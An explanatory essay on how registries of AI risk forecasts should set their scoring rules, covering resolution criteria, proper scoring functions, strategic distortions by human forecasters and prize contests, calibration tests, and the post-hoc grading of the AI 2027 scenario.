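# Should public registries of AI risk claims fix their scoring rules before collecting claims?

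## What does fixing the scoring rules in advance mean?

A registry of AI risk claims is a public, dated record of what laboratories, researchers and commentators say about whether, when or how AI will become dangerous. It keeps these claims so that someone can grade them later. The scoring rules are everything needed to grade a claim, from the definition of the event to the choice of judge. A rules-first registry publishes its scoring rules before it accepts any claims, as forecasting tournaments do. A claims-first archive stores claims as people made them, and its keepers decide later how to grade them.

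Grading even an ordinary claim takes many decisions. In 2025 Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, wrote that it seemed the world would get "really dangerous AI capabilities that could cause a very serious incident" that year. By serious he meant billions in damage or at least hundreds of deaths. In *2025 in AI predictions*, on the forum LessWrong, jessicata copied the claim into a yearly collection and later graded it "Likely false", citing the lack of any strong indication that it was true.

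That verdict looks reasonable if the claim was about an incident, but Brundage's sentence is about capabilities that *could* cause one, and those might exist without anybody dying. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that OpenAI's own risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats rose from medium to high during 2025. A model could reach "high" by giving people with basic training meaningful help in creating such a threat. A grader who used that level as the test could make a decent case for marking Brundage right.

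The incident reading also has problems. In *What could small scale disasters from AI look like*, someone drafting a forecasting question asked whether an event "precipitated by AI" would kill at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion of damage by 2032. A reader brought up MCAS, the Boeing flight-control software that people blame for more than 100 deaths. The reader granted that MCAS is not AI, but asked how much AI a similar system would need to contain before a crash counted, and whether it would count if the AI performed reasonably well and people used it badly. The person drafting the question did not feel well placed to judge. Brundage's confidence is also hard to score, because it is expressed as "seems" and "from what I can tell" rather than as a probability, and a grader who wants a probability has to invent one.

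### The four layers of scoring rules

These decisions fall into four layers: the resolution criteria, the scoring function, the weights and selection of claims, and the judges and date.

Resolution criteria are the written conditions that decide whether the predicted event happened. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* compares questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site where people enter probabilities, and Manifold, a prediction market that runs largely on play money. Questions that sound nearly identical have quite different criteria. Two Metaculus questions on disasters before 2032 require an AI malfunction, so disasters that a human ordered or that came from human negligence do not count. A Manifold question about $1 billion of damage treats each death as $10 million, ignores falls in share prices, and requires that AI took part in the decisions behind the disaster. Another Manifold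 question, which requires a million deaths or $100 billion of damage before 2030, accepts misuse and use in conflict. Traders gave it a 32% probability, higher than they gave an AI disaster killing 100,000 people before 2029. The post attributes the gap to the looser criteria, though the later deadline and thin trading (28 people had bet on the 100,000-death question) probably contributed.

Criteria also need a source of evidence that will exist at the deadline. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes instructions for an AI agent that writes forecasting questions. One example of a question to avoid is whether AI investment will pass $150 billion according to a report by "Gartner, McKinsey, or similar". Nobody can be sure that such a report will appear.

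The scoring function is the formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Statisticians usually call this formula alone a "scoring rule". Archives often give verbal grades instead, but they need a formula as soon as anyone adds the grades up. *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* labels the status of 53 predictions from AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress. It lists 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule and 10 as on track, which together make 51% of the total. Counting only the confirmed ones gives 26%. The State of AI Report, which grades its own yearly predictions, likewise gets 48% or 57% depending on whether partial hits earn half credit.

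Selection determines which claims count, and weights determine how much each one counts. jessicata describes the LessWrong collection as a convenience sample that favours specific, near-term predictions. Most of the predictions that had come due overestimated AI progress, but jessicata points out that people who make notable near-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI. In tournaments, the problem is more often duplication, and Metaculus typically changes a question's weight when it correlates strongly with others in the same tournament.

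Scoring rules also need to specify how forecasts are weighted over time. Metaculus averages each forecaster's score over the whole period for which a question is open. A question about an AI disaster before 2032 can resolve Yes on any day, but it can resolve No only at the end. If the average stopped on the day of the disaster, forecasters could gain by starting near 100% and gradually lowering their forecasts, because a question that ends early can only resolve Yes. Metaculus avoids this problem by scoring the days left after an early resolution as zero. Its *Scores FAQ* explains the problem using a Moon landing as an example, and gives the general condition that the weights at least "be decided in advance".

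The last part of the scoring rules is who judges the claims and when. On Manifold, the judge is often the person who wrote the question. For the 2025 round of a survey on AI progress, the forecaster Eli Lifland chose the scoring method and decided how the questions resolved. He stayed anonymous on the leaderboard for that reason, as he explains in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

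A registry can fix some layers of its scoring rules and leave others open. One bet in jessicata's collection depends on whether a named person will say, on 31 December 2030, that AI has generated any interesting mathematical research. The two bettors fixed the judge, the date and the stake ($1,000), but left the meaning of "interesting" entirely to the judge.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

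For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a 0.7 probability to a serious AI incident this year scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher scores are better, and the best possible score is zero. The same forecast of 0.7 scores ln 0.7 ≈ −0.36 if the incident happens and ln 0.3 ≈ −1.20 if it does not. A forecaster who gave zero probability to the actual outcome scores minus infinity, so Metaculus limits yes-or-no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

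Even the term "Brier score" needs a precise definition, because versions differ in sign and scale. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, credit the score to Brier in 1950 but write it as a reward, with the sign reversed and the size doubled, so a 0.7 forecast earns −0.18 if the event happens and −0.98 if it doesn't. Epoch AI displays forecasting results on a "Brier Index" that adjusts for question difficulty and runs from 0 to 100%, where higher is better.

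Both scores are proper, which means that forecasters expect their best score from reporting the probability they really believe. For the Brier score this takes two lines to show. Let q be what the forecaster believes and p what the forecaster reports. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only p, and the expression is smallest when p = q. For a forecaster whose belief is 0.7, honestly reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, reporting 0.9 gives 0.25, and reporting 1 gives 0.30. Gneiting and Raftery call a scoring function strictly proper when, as here, only the honest report gets the best expected score.

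Many formulas that look sensible fail this test. One example is a score equal to the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, where higher is better. Metaculus illustrates the problem with the roll of a fair die, which has about a 17% chance of landing on six. A forecaster who honestly reports that chance expects a score of about 0.72, while one who reports 5% expects 0.80, and one who reports zero expects an even higher score. Under that formula, anyone who thought an AI catastrophe was less than 50% likely would expect the best score by reporting a probability of zero.

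Requiring a proper scoring rule still leaves a choice of function. Imagine ten AI risk claims, of which one comes true. A sceptic gave each of them 1% and a worrier gave each 30%. The sceptic has the better average Brier score, 0.10 against 0.13. The worrier has the better average logarithmic score, −0.44 against −0.47, because the logarithmic rule heavily penalises giving 1% to the event that happened. *Choosing a Strictly Proper Scoring Rule* also tried a wide variety of strictly proper functions in the context of forecasting world events and found that conclusions varied greatly between them.

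### The two designs, step by step

In a rules-first registry, someone writes a question about a risk, with resolution criteria and a closing date. The registry publishes these and its scoring function before anyone enters a probability. Forecasters can usually revise their probabilities until the question closes. A judge compares events with the criteria, and the registry calculates scores using the published function. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) opened on 28 September 2023 and concerned attacks before 1 January 2025 that used large language models "in some important way". It drew 132 forecasters, and Metaculus resolved it No on 31 December 2024.

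Even there, not every layer was fixed. The phrase "in some important way" left the judge considerable discretion. While the question was open, Metaculus also replaced the main scoring function for the whole site, then awarded medals retroactively, going back to the site's founding. It did let running tournaments finish under their original scoring.

A claims-first archive collects claims that people have already made in interviews, essays or posts. The archivist copies the words, notes who said them and when, and files them under the year they seem to refer to. When that year has passed, someone decides what the words meant, looks for evidence and writes a verdict. For example, jessicata has filed a statement by the AI researcher David Krueger under 2030. In it, Krueger predicts that "the real AI" is about five years away and will lead to human extinction, probably within a few years of its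 development. He did not have to define "the real AI" for the claim to be included, so whoever grades it will have to define the term.

### Three dates for fixing the rules

Someone can fix each layer before the claim, after the claim but before the outcome, or after the outcome.

Scoring rules fixed in advance can change what people claim. A forecaster who expects a Brier score has a reason to say 0.7 instead of "certainly". Forecasters who have read the criteria know whether the question is about a capability or an incident, and they can decline to answer if they dislike the criteria. None of this could have influenced Brundage, who was not answering anyone's question. A grader can still guess what probability his "seems" stands for and compute a Brier score, but a proper scoring function encourages honesty only in people who know it will apply to them.

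Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, makes a stronger claim about forecasts that consist of a single number, such as the year in which dangerous AI will arrive. In his view, forecasters must either know the scoring function beforehand or be told which summary of their beliefs to report, such as the mean. Otherwise one person may give a mean and another a median, and Gneiting argues that comparing their scores is not meaningful.

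Scoring rules set after a claim is made but before its outcome is known cannot affect what people claimed or who chose to make a claim. They do constrain the grader, who has to commit to an interpretation of the claim without knowing whom it will favour. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does some of this. It grades a 2024 essay that predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027, and states in advance what evidence would flip each verdict. Such commitments reduce bias but don't remove it. A grader who dislikes the essay can still choose a harsh test. Outcomes also rarely become known all at once, and the scorecard already had three predictions on track and one clearly wrong when its author set the conditions.

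Retrofitted scoring means choosing or changing the rules after the outcome is known, and it gives the grader the most freedom. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. jessicata marked this "False in the relevant sense", adding that the number of lines was not a relevant metric. A commenter replied that lines are a fairly natural way to measure an amount of code, and probably what Amodei had meant. Even if both acted in good faith, the grade depended on which metric someone chose after the deadline.

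The layers can also be fixed at different times. Metaculus published the resolution criteria before forecasters entered their probabilities, but for forecasts made before late 2023, it chose the scoring function behind the medals years after some of the outcomes. The old points system was also proper, so those forecasters had good reason to be honest, but they could not have known how the site would eventually rank them.

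Rules set before a claim is made are also set before its outcome is known, so a registry that fixes its rules first gets both effects together. The usual comparison, between a tournament and an archive graded in hindsight, is therefore a poor test of whether rules must come before claims. An archive could accept a claim on Monday, publish criteria for it on Tuesday, and have much the same protection against hindsight as a tournament, even though the claim's author had not seen the criteria when making it.

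## How does knowing the rules change what forecasters report?

Even an honest forecaster can need to know the scoring rules, because a belief about the future usually contains more than one number. Suppose a researcher is sure that a serious AI incident will happen and is unsure only about the year. She gives 30% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 15% to 2029, 20% to 2032 and 20% to 2045. A journalist asks for her forecast. The most likely year (the mode) is 2027. The median is 2029, the first year by which she thinks the incident is more likely than not to have happened. The mean is about 2032, because the 20% chance of 2045 pulls it upward. All three are honest answers, but they do differently under different scores:

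| Year she reports | Chance of naming the exact year | Expected error in years | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 30% | 5.05 | 71 |
| 2029 | 15% | 4.55 | 54 |
| 2032 | 20% | 5.15 | 45 |

She should say 2027 (her mode) if the archive marks years right or wrong, 2029 (her median) if it counts how many years she was off, and 2032 (her mean) if it squares the error. If she tells the journalist 2027 and an archivist later counts years, she can expect to do worse than a colleague with identical beliefs who said 2029. So nobody can grade "my forecast is 2027" fairly without knowing which of the three she meant. Krueger's "about five years away" is ambiguous in the same way. The mean is also a problem for AI risk claims because the incident may never happen. If she gave that even a small probability, she would have no finite mean to report, but she would still have a median as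 long as she thought "never" less than 50% likely.

This is why Gneiting wants forecasters to be given either the scoring function or a named target before they answer. A registry that takes the second option must name the target before collecting claims, but it can choose the scoring function afterward. If it asks for means, for example, it can later choose squared error or any of a whole family of other functions that also make the mean the best report.

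When a scoring rule doesn't match the statistic that forecasters report, it can rank an informed forecaster below uninformed ones, as Gneiting's simulation shows. Three forecasters predict a volatile asset price 100,000 times. A "statistician" knows the process that generates the price, including its current volatility, and reports the mean. An "optimist" says 5 every day and a "pessimist" says 0.05, although the price averages about 1 in the long run. On average absolute error, where lower is better, the pessimist scores 0.96 and the statistician 0.97. On relative error, which divides the error by the forecast, the optimist scores best, with 0.87 against the statistician's 0.97.

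The price is usually low and occasionally very high, so its median is less than half its mean. The statistician reported means, but the median minimises expected absolute error. Once she knows that absolute error is the score, she reports the median and gets 0.86, easily beating the pessimist. For relative error her best report is about 2.4 times the mean, and for percentage error it is as close to zero as possible. Deaths or damage from AI incidents could well be distributed similarly, with small totals in most years and a rare enormous one. A forecaster who said "almost none" every year might then beat a well-informed one on absolute error.

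### Working out the target afterwards

Sometimes a grader can infer a target that nobody stated. If a forecaster reports medians, outcomes should fall below the forecast about half the time. If the forecaster reports means, the errors should average out to zero. Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting (2019), in *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive*, used this idea to build a statistical method that searches a long series of forecasts and outcomes for the target under which the errors show no pattern the forecaster could have foreseen. They tried it on the US Federal Reserve's forecasts of economic growth and a European weather centre's forecasts of rain in London. Both sets of forecasts tended to overstate when extreme values were expected, so a grader who treated them as means would have misread them.

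The method assumes that the forecaster uses the available information well. It cannot distinguish a mean from a median if the forecaster's beliefs are symmetric, because the two are then equal. It also cannot identify the exact penalty for errors that the forecaster had in mind, since many penalties lead to the same report. The main obstacle for AI risk claims is that someone who has named one year for one catastrophe has left no series of forecasts to analyse.

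The VIEWS competition, in which teams forecast armed conflict in Africa, shows what can happen when graders apply a score that forecasters were not aiming at. Teams predicted the change in monthly deaths from state-based violence, on a logarithmic scale, two to seven months ahead. The announcement named mean squared error as the score. The organisers also wanted to measure whether forecasts got the direction of change right, and *The Results of a Prediction Competition* describes the new metrics they added for direction and distance. One of these, TADDA, adds a penalty to the absolute error if the forecast and the outcome lie on opposite sides of a narrow band around zero. On TADDA, no submitted model beat a model that always predicted no change.

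Bracher, Rüter and colleagues explain why in *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023). Anyone who predicts a clear rise risks the penalty if deaths fall, and can avoid it by predicting a change close to zero. In their example, the forecaster's beliefs have a mean of 0.167 and a median of 0.120, but the report with the best expected TADDA score is only about 0.060. Reporting the mean can even have a slightly worse expected score than reporting zero. The no-change model also benefited because 72% of the actual changes were exactly zero.

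Bracher and colleagues then built a simple forecast from each country's last nine months of data and reported it in two ways. Lower scores are better on both measures:

| What they reported | TADDA | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| The mean of the forecast | 0.382 | 0.575 |
| The value that suits TADDA best | 0.363 | 0.662 |
| No change, every time | 0.374 | 0.800 |

The first two rows use the same information about the conflicts. Only the tailored version beats "no change" on TADDA, but the tailoring raises its squared error.

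The competition's scoring committee relied mainly on squared error, which seems fair because the teams had notice of that score. If the organisers had announced TADDA as the main score from the start, teams would have had good reason to submit forecasts near zero, and those forecasts would have been less informative. Announcing a score early therefore makes a badly chosen score more harmful. A registry that collected forecasts of yearly AI incidents and penalised people for getting the direction wrong could receive many forecasts of no change.

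### Full probabilities and the choice of winner

Forecasters who report a probability for every possible outcome don't have to choose how to summarize their beliefs. They also don't need to know which proper scoring function the registry will use, as long as they trust that it will use one and care only about their expected score. A registry could collect probabilities now and choose between the Brier and logarithmic scores next month, and these forecasters would still do best by reporting honestly.

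The registry would still be choosing who wins, as with the sceptic and the worrier. In a hypothetical case, ten predicted dangers all materialise. Forecaster A gave each of them 60%, while forecaster B gave nine of them 90% and the tenth 1%. B wins on the average Brier score, with 0.107 against 0.160. A wins on the average logarithmic loss (the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, so that lower is better), with 0.511 against 0.555. B's forecast for the tenth danger scores 0.98 under the Brier score, where the maximum is 1, and 4.6 under the logarithmic loss, which has no maximum. If that danger was the catastrophe everyone cared about, many people would reasonably want the harsher penalty, but a grader who chooses it after the outcomes are known already knows that it favours A.

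Proper scoring functions can rank the same forecasters differently, and more data would not necessarily change that. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give the example of an event with a true probability of 0.7, for which one forecaster says 0.9 and another says 0.51. The second has the better expected Brier score, but the first has the better expected spherical score, which is also proper. If they made the same errors on thousands of similar events, the two functions would still rank them differently. A forecaster who reported 0.7 would have a better expected score than both under every strictly proper function, so the choice of function matters only among people who are wrong to some degree, which presumably includes everyone who forecasts AI risk. A registry could report several scores, but a single prize or ranking has to be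 based on one of them.

Forecasters also need the published formula to be proper in practice. Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell, two forecasting platforms, averaged Brier scores over the days a question was open. If a question resolved early, they averaged only over the days up to that point, which is the mistake that Metaculus avoids. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, worked out how much this could matter. In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening after two weeks. Otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves No. A forecaster reports p for the first two weeks and zero after that, so the expected score is

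0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p².

If the event happens, the first two weeks make up the whole average. If it doesn't, they are only two of its 52 weeks, so a high early forecast adds very little penalty. The expression is smallest at p ≈ 0.74, so someone who believes the probability is 10% does best by reporting 74%.

The flaw would affect a question such as "Will AI cause a disaster before 2032?", but it isn't clear how often forecasters exploited it. Sempere and Lawsen found suspiciously high early probabilities on a question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, but they doubt that people inflated them deliberately. Forecasters may just learn from the feedback a platform gives them. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the problem and had raised it during an earlier government-funded tournament, where other participants voted against fixing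 it. Publishing a formula lets outsiders check it, but it also shows forecasters what to exploit.

Even a proper scoring function can lead forecasters to skip questions if a platform ranks them by their average score. Sempere and Lawsen show that a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.09 should skip every question with a true probability between 10% and 90%, even if she knows that probability exactly, because her expected score on it is worse than her average. A registry that ranked experts this way would discourage them from answering the questions on which people are most uncertain. To prevent this, it could require everyone to answer every question, or use the median forecast for any question an expert skips.

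### Forecasters who want to look well informed

People who speak publicly about AI risk usually have more at stake than their expected score. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models one other motive, the wish to look well informed. Ottaviani and Sørensen had economic forecasters in mind, but their model doesn't depend on what is being forecast.

Everyone in the model shares a starting estimate μ, which one can think of as the consensus. Each forecaster also has private evidence pointing to a value s. The reliability of each is its precision, which is one divided by the variance. The consensus has precision ν and the private evidence has precision τ. The honest forecast is an average weighted by precision:

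h = (τs + νμ) / (τ + ν).

Suppose the consensus forecast is that dangerous AI will arrive in 2036, a forecaster's private evidence points to 2028, and the two are equally reliable. Her honest forecast is 2032.

Now suppose the public judges her after the event, using everything it knows. It mostly wants to learn how good her private evidence was, since anyone can repeat the consensus. If she says 2032 and the public assumes she is honest, it can infer that her evidence pointed to 2028. But she expects the event in 2032, so she expects that evidence to look about four years off. She would look better if the public thought her evidence had pointed to 2032, and she can give that impression by saying 2034, as an honest forecaster with that evidence would. In general, Ottaviani and Sørensen show that forecasters shade their forecasts toward the consensus if the public takes them at face value.

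A sensible public would eventually notice the shading and correct for it, which would remove the benefit. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that there is then no equilibrium in which forecasters reveal everything they know, and forecasts become vague. In the example they solve, the forecaster reveals only whether her evidence lies above or below the consensus. An AI risk claim of this kind would be "sooner than most people think." We can't infer from the model why any particular person speaks vaguely, and many people do so because they are unsure or are talking casually.

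The result changes if the public commits beforehand to judging only the distance between the forecast and the outcome, without trying to infer what evidence the forecaster had. Her best strategy is then to report 2032. A simple rule announced in advance can therefore get more information out of forecasters than a cleverer judgment made afterwards. Announcing the rule between the claim and the outcome would be too late, because she would already have said 2034 or something vague. This seems to be the clearest theoretical argument for fixing rules before collecting claims.

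How far this carries over to a real registry is uncertain, because even if the registry commits to a formula, employers and journalists may still judge forecasters however they like. Sempere and Lawsen similarly point out that people on forecasting platforms can care more about their reputation elsewhere than about the platform's own rewards, and can choose which of their results to publicise.

The direction of the bias also depends on whether forecasters know how good their evidence is. In the basic model they don't. If they do, the better ones have a reason to show it by departing from the consensus, which pushes forecasts toward exaggeration. Ottaviani and Sørensen also set aside forecasters who want to influence what others do, which is a large omission for AI risk. The head of an AI company may want investment and a campaigner may want regulation, and either might accept a poor score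 years later in exchange for attention now.

### Forecasters who want to win

Publishing the rules doesn't produce honesty if the rules reward only the winner. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's second model, a large number of forecasters compete, and those closest to the outcome share a prize. The weight that each puts on private evidence rises from τ / (τ + ν) to

C = (√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ) / 2ν.

If private evidence and the consensus are equally reliable, the weight on private evidence rises from 0.5 to about 0.62. The forecaster who expects 2032 now says 2031. This small shift barely lowers her chance of being right, and it takes her further from the crowd around the consensus, so she shares the prize with fewer people if she wins.

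*Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen, 2013) combines the two motives in one model. In this model, forecasters are honest only if the motive to move toward the consensus exactly balances the motive to move away from it. In principle, a reader who knew the strength of each motive could often undo the distortion and recover the honest forecast. A registry that scores the number as stated makes no such correction. The paper reviews mixed evidence. Two studies of financial analysts found signs of exaggeration, while a study of stock recommendations found market reactions consistent with herding. It would therefore be risky to assume that published AI forecasts lean toward the consensus, or that they lean away from it.

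The problem with prizes goes well beyond this model. Suppose two forecasters believe an event has probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, and the one with the better Brier score wins a prize. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 0.95 instead, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance. Exaggerating quadruples her chance of winning, even though the Brier score is a proper scoring rule.

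Witkowski and colleagues prove that no single-prize contest can make honesty strictly the best policy if it picks the winner without randomness. With the rivals' forecasts fixed, a forecaster either wins or loses under each possible combination of events, so there are only finitely many patterns of winning and losing. But she can report infinitely many different probabilities, so some different reports must lead to the same pattern. If her honest forecast is one of those reports, she has no reason to prefer it to the others.

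Contestants do act on these incentives. Witkowski and colleagues cite the winner of a 2017 contest on the data science platform Kaggle to predict US college basketball games. He modelled both the games and what his competitors were likely to submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a tournament with five questions and 30 other participants, in which one forecaster knew the true distribution behind every question. She finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when she reported honestly and 17.3% of the time when she distorted two of her forecasts. The incentive to distort a single forecast shrank considerably once the tournament had about ten questions, but a registry of AI catastrophes may wait a long time for ten useful outcomes.

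Witkowski and colleagues' solution is to pick the winner by lottery. For a single event with n forecasters, each one wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others),

where the score comes from a strictly proper function that runs from 0 to 1, such as one minus the Brier score. Everyone starts with an equal chance and gains or loses according to relative accuracy. A forecaster can't change the other scores, so she maximises her chance of winning by maximising her own expected score, which means being honest. In the example above, the forecaster who believes 0.8 gives herself a 50.5% chance if she says so and a 49.4% chance if she says 0.95.

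The result depends largely on luck. With n forecasters, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so a perfect forecaster in a field of 100 wins at most 2% of the time, even against hopeless rivals. With many events, a registry can run a separate lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win. This guarantee requires that the events be independent and that forecasters treat them as independent. AI risk claims often aren't independent. Predictions about AI-assisted cyberattacks, misbehaving agents and automated research might all depend on how quickly the same models improve. In the extreme case where every event has the same outcome, a thousand events are no more useful than one for identifying the best forecaster.

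The lottery also needs a score with a limited range, which rules out the ordinary logarithmic score. Witkowski and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, no contest that rewards honesty can reliably favour the more accurate forecaster if accuracy is measured by an unlimited score. A registry with a severe penalty for ruling out a catastrophe would need to cap that penalty or drop the single prize. Metaculus's limits of 0.1% and 99.9% on forecasts act as such a cap.

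Any reward for beating others also gives people a reason to keep their arguments to themselves. Sempere and Lawsen describe a Metaculus tournament on AI progress with a $50,000 prize. After a first round with little activity, the organisers required each participant to publish at least three comments in later rounds. One top-ten Metaculus forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen about commenting less over time, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, after realising that it was better for them not to share. Losing these arguments would be serious for a registry of AI risk claims, since the reasons for a forecast may be more useful than the number. Sempere and Lawsen suggest rewarding groups for their joint accuracy, which gives members a reason to help each other.

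### Can someone who knows nothing pass the test?

A registry may want to certify that someone has real knowledge of AI risk, as well as rank people against each other. One obvious test is calibration, which requires, for example, that roughly 70% of the events to which a forecaster gave about a 70% chance happen. But *A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) describes a 1998 proof by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra that a forecaster can pass this test in the long run without knowing anything about the events. The forecaster chooses each forecast at random, with odds that guarantee eventual calibration whatever happens.

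Later theorems extend this to a very broad class of tests. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) sets out the general result. It covers any test that uses only a person's forecasts and what then happened, and that anyone who knew the true probabilities would be very likely to pass. A person who knows nothing can also be very likely to pass such a test, whatever happens.

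For a finite amount of data, the proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. If the forecaster knew how nature would generate the events, she could pass by reporting the true probabilities. The minimax theorem, a classic result in game theory, then implies that she has a randomised strategy that works almost as well without this knowledge. The proof shows that such a strategy exists but doesn't give a method for constructing it, so cheating a complicated test might be very hard.

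The strategy depends on the test, so it matters whether the forecaster knows the test in advance. This gives claims-first archives one advantage. Olszewski and Sandroni note that no single strategy can beat every test of this kind, so an ignorant expert who has no idea which test is coming can't be confident of passing. The advantage is fairly fragile. If the expert knows the odds of the tester choosing each test, there is again a strategy that is likely to pass. And a tester who keeps the test secret could pick one after seeing the outcomes, unless somebody else holds a dated copy.

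The theorems don't apply to some tests. Olszewski and Sandroni construct one in which the expert must submit a complete theory, including what she would have forecast after events that never took place. No random strategy is guaranteed to pass it. They are careful not to claim that an ignorant expert would probably fail, and they don't confidently recommend the test for practical use. Sandroni and Shmaya's test uses only actual forecasts and outcomes, but it needs an infinite amount of data and a process in which the order of events carries no information, as with repeated tosses of a coin of unknown bias. If only one of these conditions holds, the impossibility result still applies. Neither holds for AI risk, since outcomes are few and the technology keeps changing.

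These theorems are about tests that people pass or fail, so they don't undermine proper scoring functions. If an event happens every second day, someone who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated, and so is someone who has spotted the pattern and alternates between 0% and 100%. Both pass a calibration test, but the first has an average Brier score of 0.25 and the second has a perfect score of 0.

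However, a score of 0.25 does not by itself show how good a forecaster is. If q in the earlier formula for the expected score, (p − q)² + q(1 − q), is the event's true probability instead of the forecaster's belief, the first term measures the forecaster's error and the second measures how unpredictable the event was. A person who says 50% about a fair coin also averages 0.25, and nobody could do better on average. So a registry that called people experts only if they scored below 0.2 would reject even a forecaster who always gave the true probabilities, if the events were hard enough to predict.

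Comparing two people's scores on the same events avoids this problem, because the unpredictability term is the same for both and cancels out. *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2016) uses this comparison in a contract that pays each expert the difference between her own Brier score and her rival's (written so that higher is better), plus a small bonus. An expert who knows the true probability expects to earn at least the bonus, whatever the rival says. An uninformed expert could expect to lose money if her rival is informed, so she turns the contract down if she judges it by its worst case. The contract works even with a single event, which is attractive for rare catastrophes.

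The contract deters ignorant experts only if they are extremely cautious, so a bolder one might accept it. Two ignorant experts would also both collect the bonus if they gave identical forecasts, which could easily happen among people who read the same AI forecasts. But an informed expert has no reason to exaggerate, because the payment depends on the size of the gap between the two experts and coming first earns nothing extra.

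## How far can a score be shaped after the outcome is known?

A grader who starts work after the outcome is known can change a score a lot without getting any fact wrong. *AI 2027*, a scenario released in April 2025, is a useful case because its authors graded it themselves and published most of their working. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened.

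The authors estimated a "pace of progress" for each numerical prediction. A pace of 100% means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted, and 50% means half as fast. Their headline figure was about 65%. To get it, they had to decide which predictions to count, what the words meant, which baseline to measure from, how to score predictions that partly came true, and how to average the results. Anyone who sets scoring rules after the outcomes are known faces the same decisions.

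### Averaging the results

Seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power. Averaging by category, the authors found that progress was 58–66% of the predicted pace. They also calculated a mean of 75% and a median of 84% across the 15 individual predictions. Computing power was mostly on pace, so counting it seven times presumably pulled the average up.

The authors preferred the category average. They explained in a footnote that their main uncertainty is what AI will be able to do with a given amount of computing power, and that they can track abilities more directly. This is a good reason if the goal is to forecast AI progress, as theirs was. Another reason to average by category is that the seven predictions about computing power tend to be right or wrong together, much like the correlated questions whose weight Metaculus adjusts. The footnote's reason is weaker if the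 goal is to measure how often the authors are right, since they made all seven predictions.

The category average made the scenario look worse, so using it doesn't seem self-flattering. But the authors' expected dates for advanced AI had moved later during 2025, and a slow pace fitted their newer views. This doesn't show bias, but a reader can't rule it out. The same footnote would have been more convincing in April 2025, when nobody knew which average would be higher.

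The choice matters because the authors use the pace to forecast. In their scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, this transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, before any adjustment for slower growth in computing power and staff. The same arithmetic with the 84% median gives roughly spring 2027 to summer 2028.

Averaging by category doesn't always matter this much. The State of AI Report splits its forecasts from 2018 to 2024 into nine topics, with accuracy ranging from 38% for geopolitics and investment to 75% for industry. Averaging the nine topics gives 58%, and weighting every forecast in them equally gives 60%. The choice of weights matters most when one large group of claims did unusually well or badly, and a grader can see that only after the outcomes are known.

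### Measuring from a different baseline

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, this length grew at either 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace, depending on which curve is used as the prediction. The 0.66 figure uses the curve on an erroneous graph that the forecasters shared with their original forecast. The 1.04 figure uses a central curve from their April 2025 model.

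The authors reported both figures. Using the corrected curve makes sense for testing the model, because a mistake on a graph is not a mistake in the theory behind it. But the wrong curve was the prediction the public saw, and a forecaster who could always replace a published curve with a better one would rarely be wrong. Producing the corrected curve also involved choices. The authors used a central example of the model's runs in which AI becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027, and they adjusted the comparison for a new version of METR's tests.

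They handled another mistaken estimate in the opposite way. *AI 2027* estimated how much AI speeds up AI research. After its publication, METR reported a trial in which open-source developers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools. The authors concluded that their estimate for early 2025 had been too high. By the end of the year, their estimate of the speedup had only reached about the level they had originally given for the start of the year. They kept the original starting figure as the baseline, so the prediction scored badly.

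Suppose a scenario says that AI speeds up research by 10% in January and 20% in December, but the true figures are 0% and 10%. Measured from the scenario's original January figure, there has been no progress. If the grader corrects that figure to 0%, progress has been exactly on pace, because the actual and predicted gains are both 10 percentage points. Replying to a reader, one of the AI Futures Project authors said that the grade was "arguably" too harsh for this reason.

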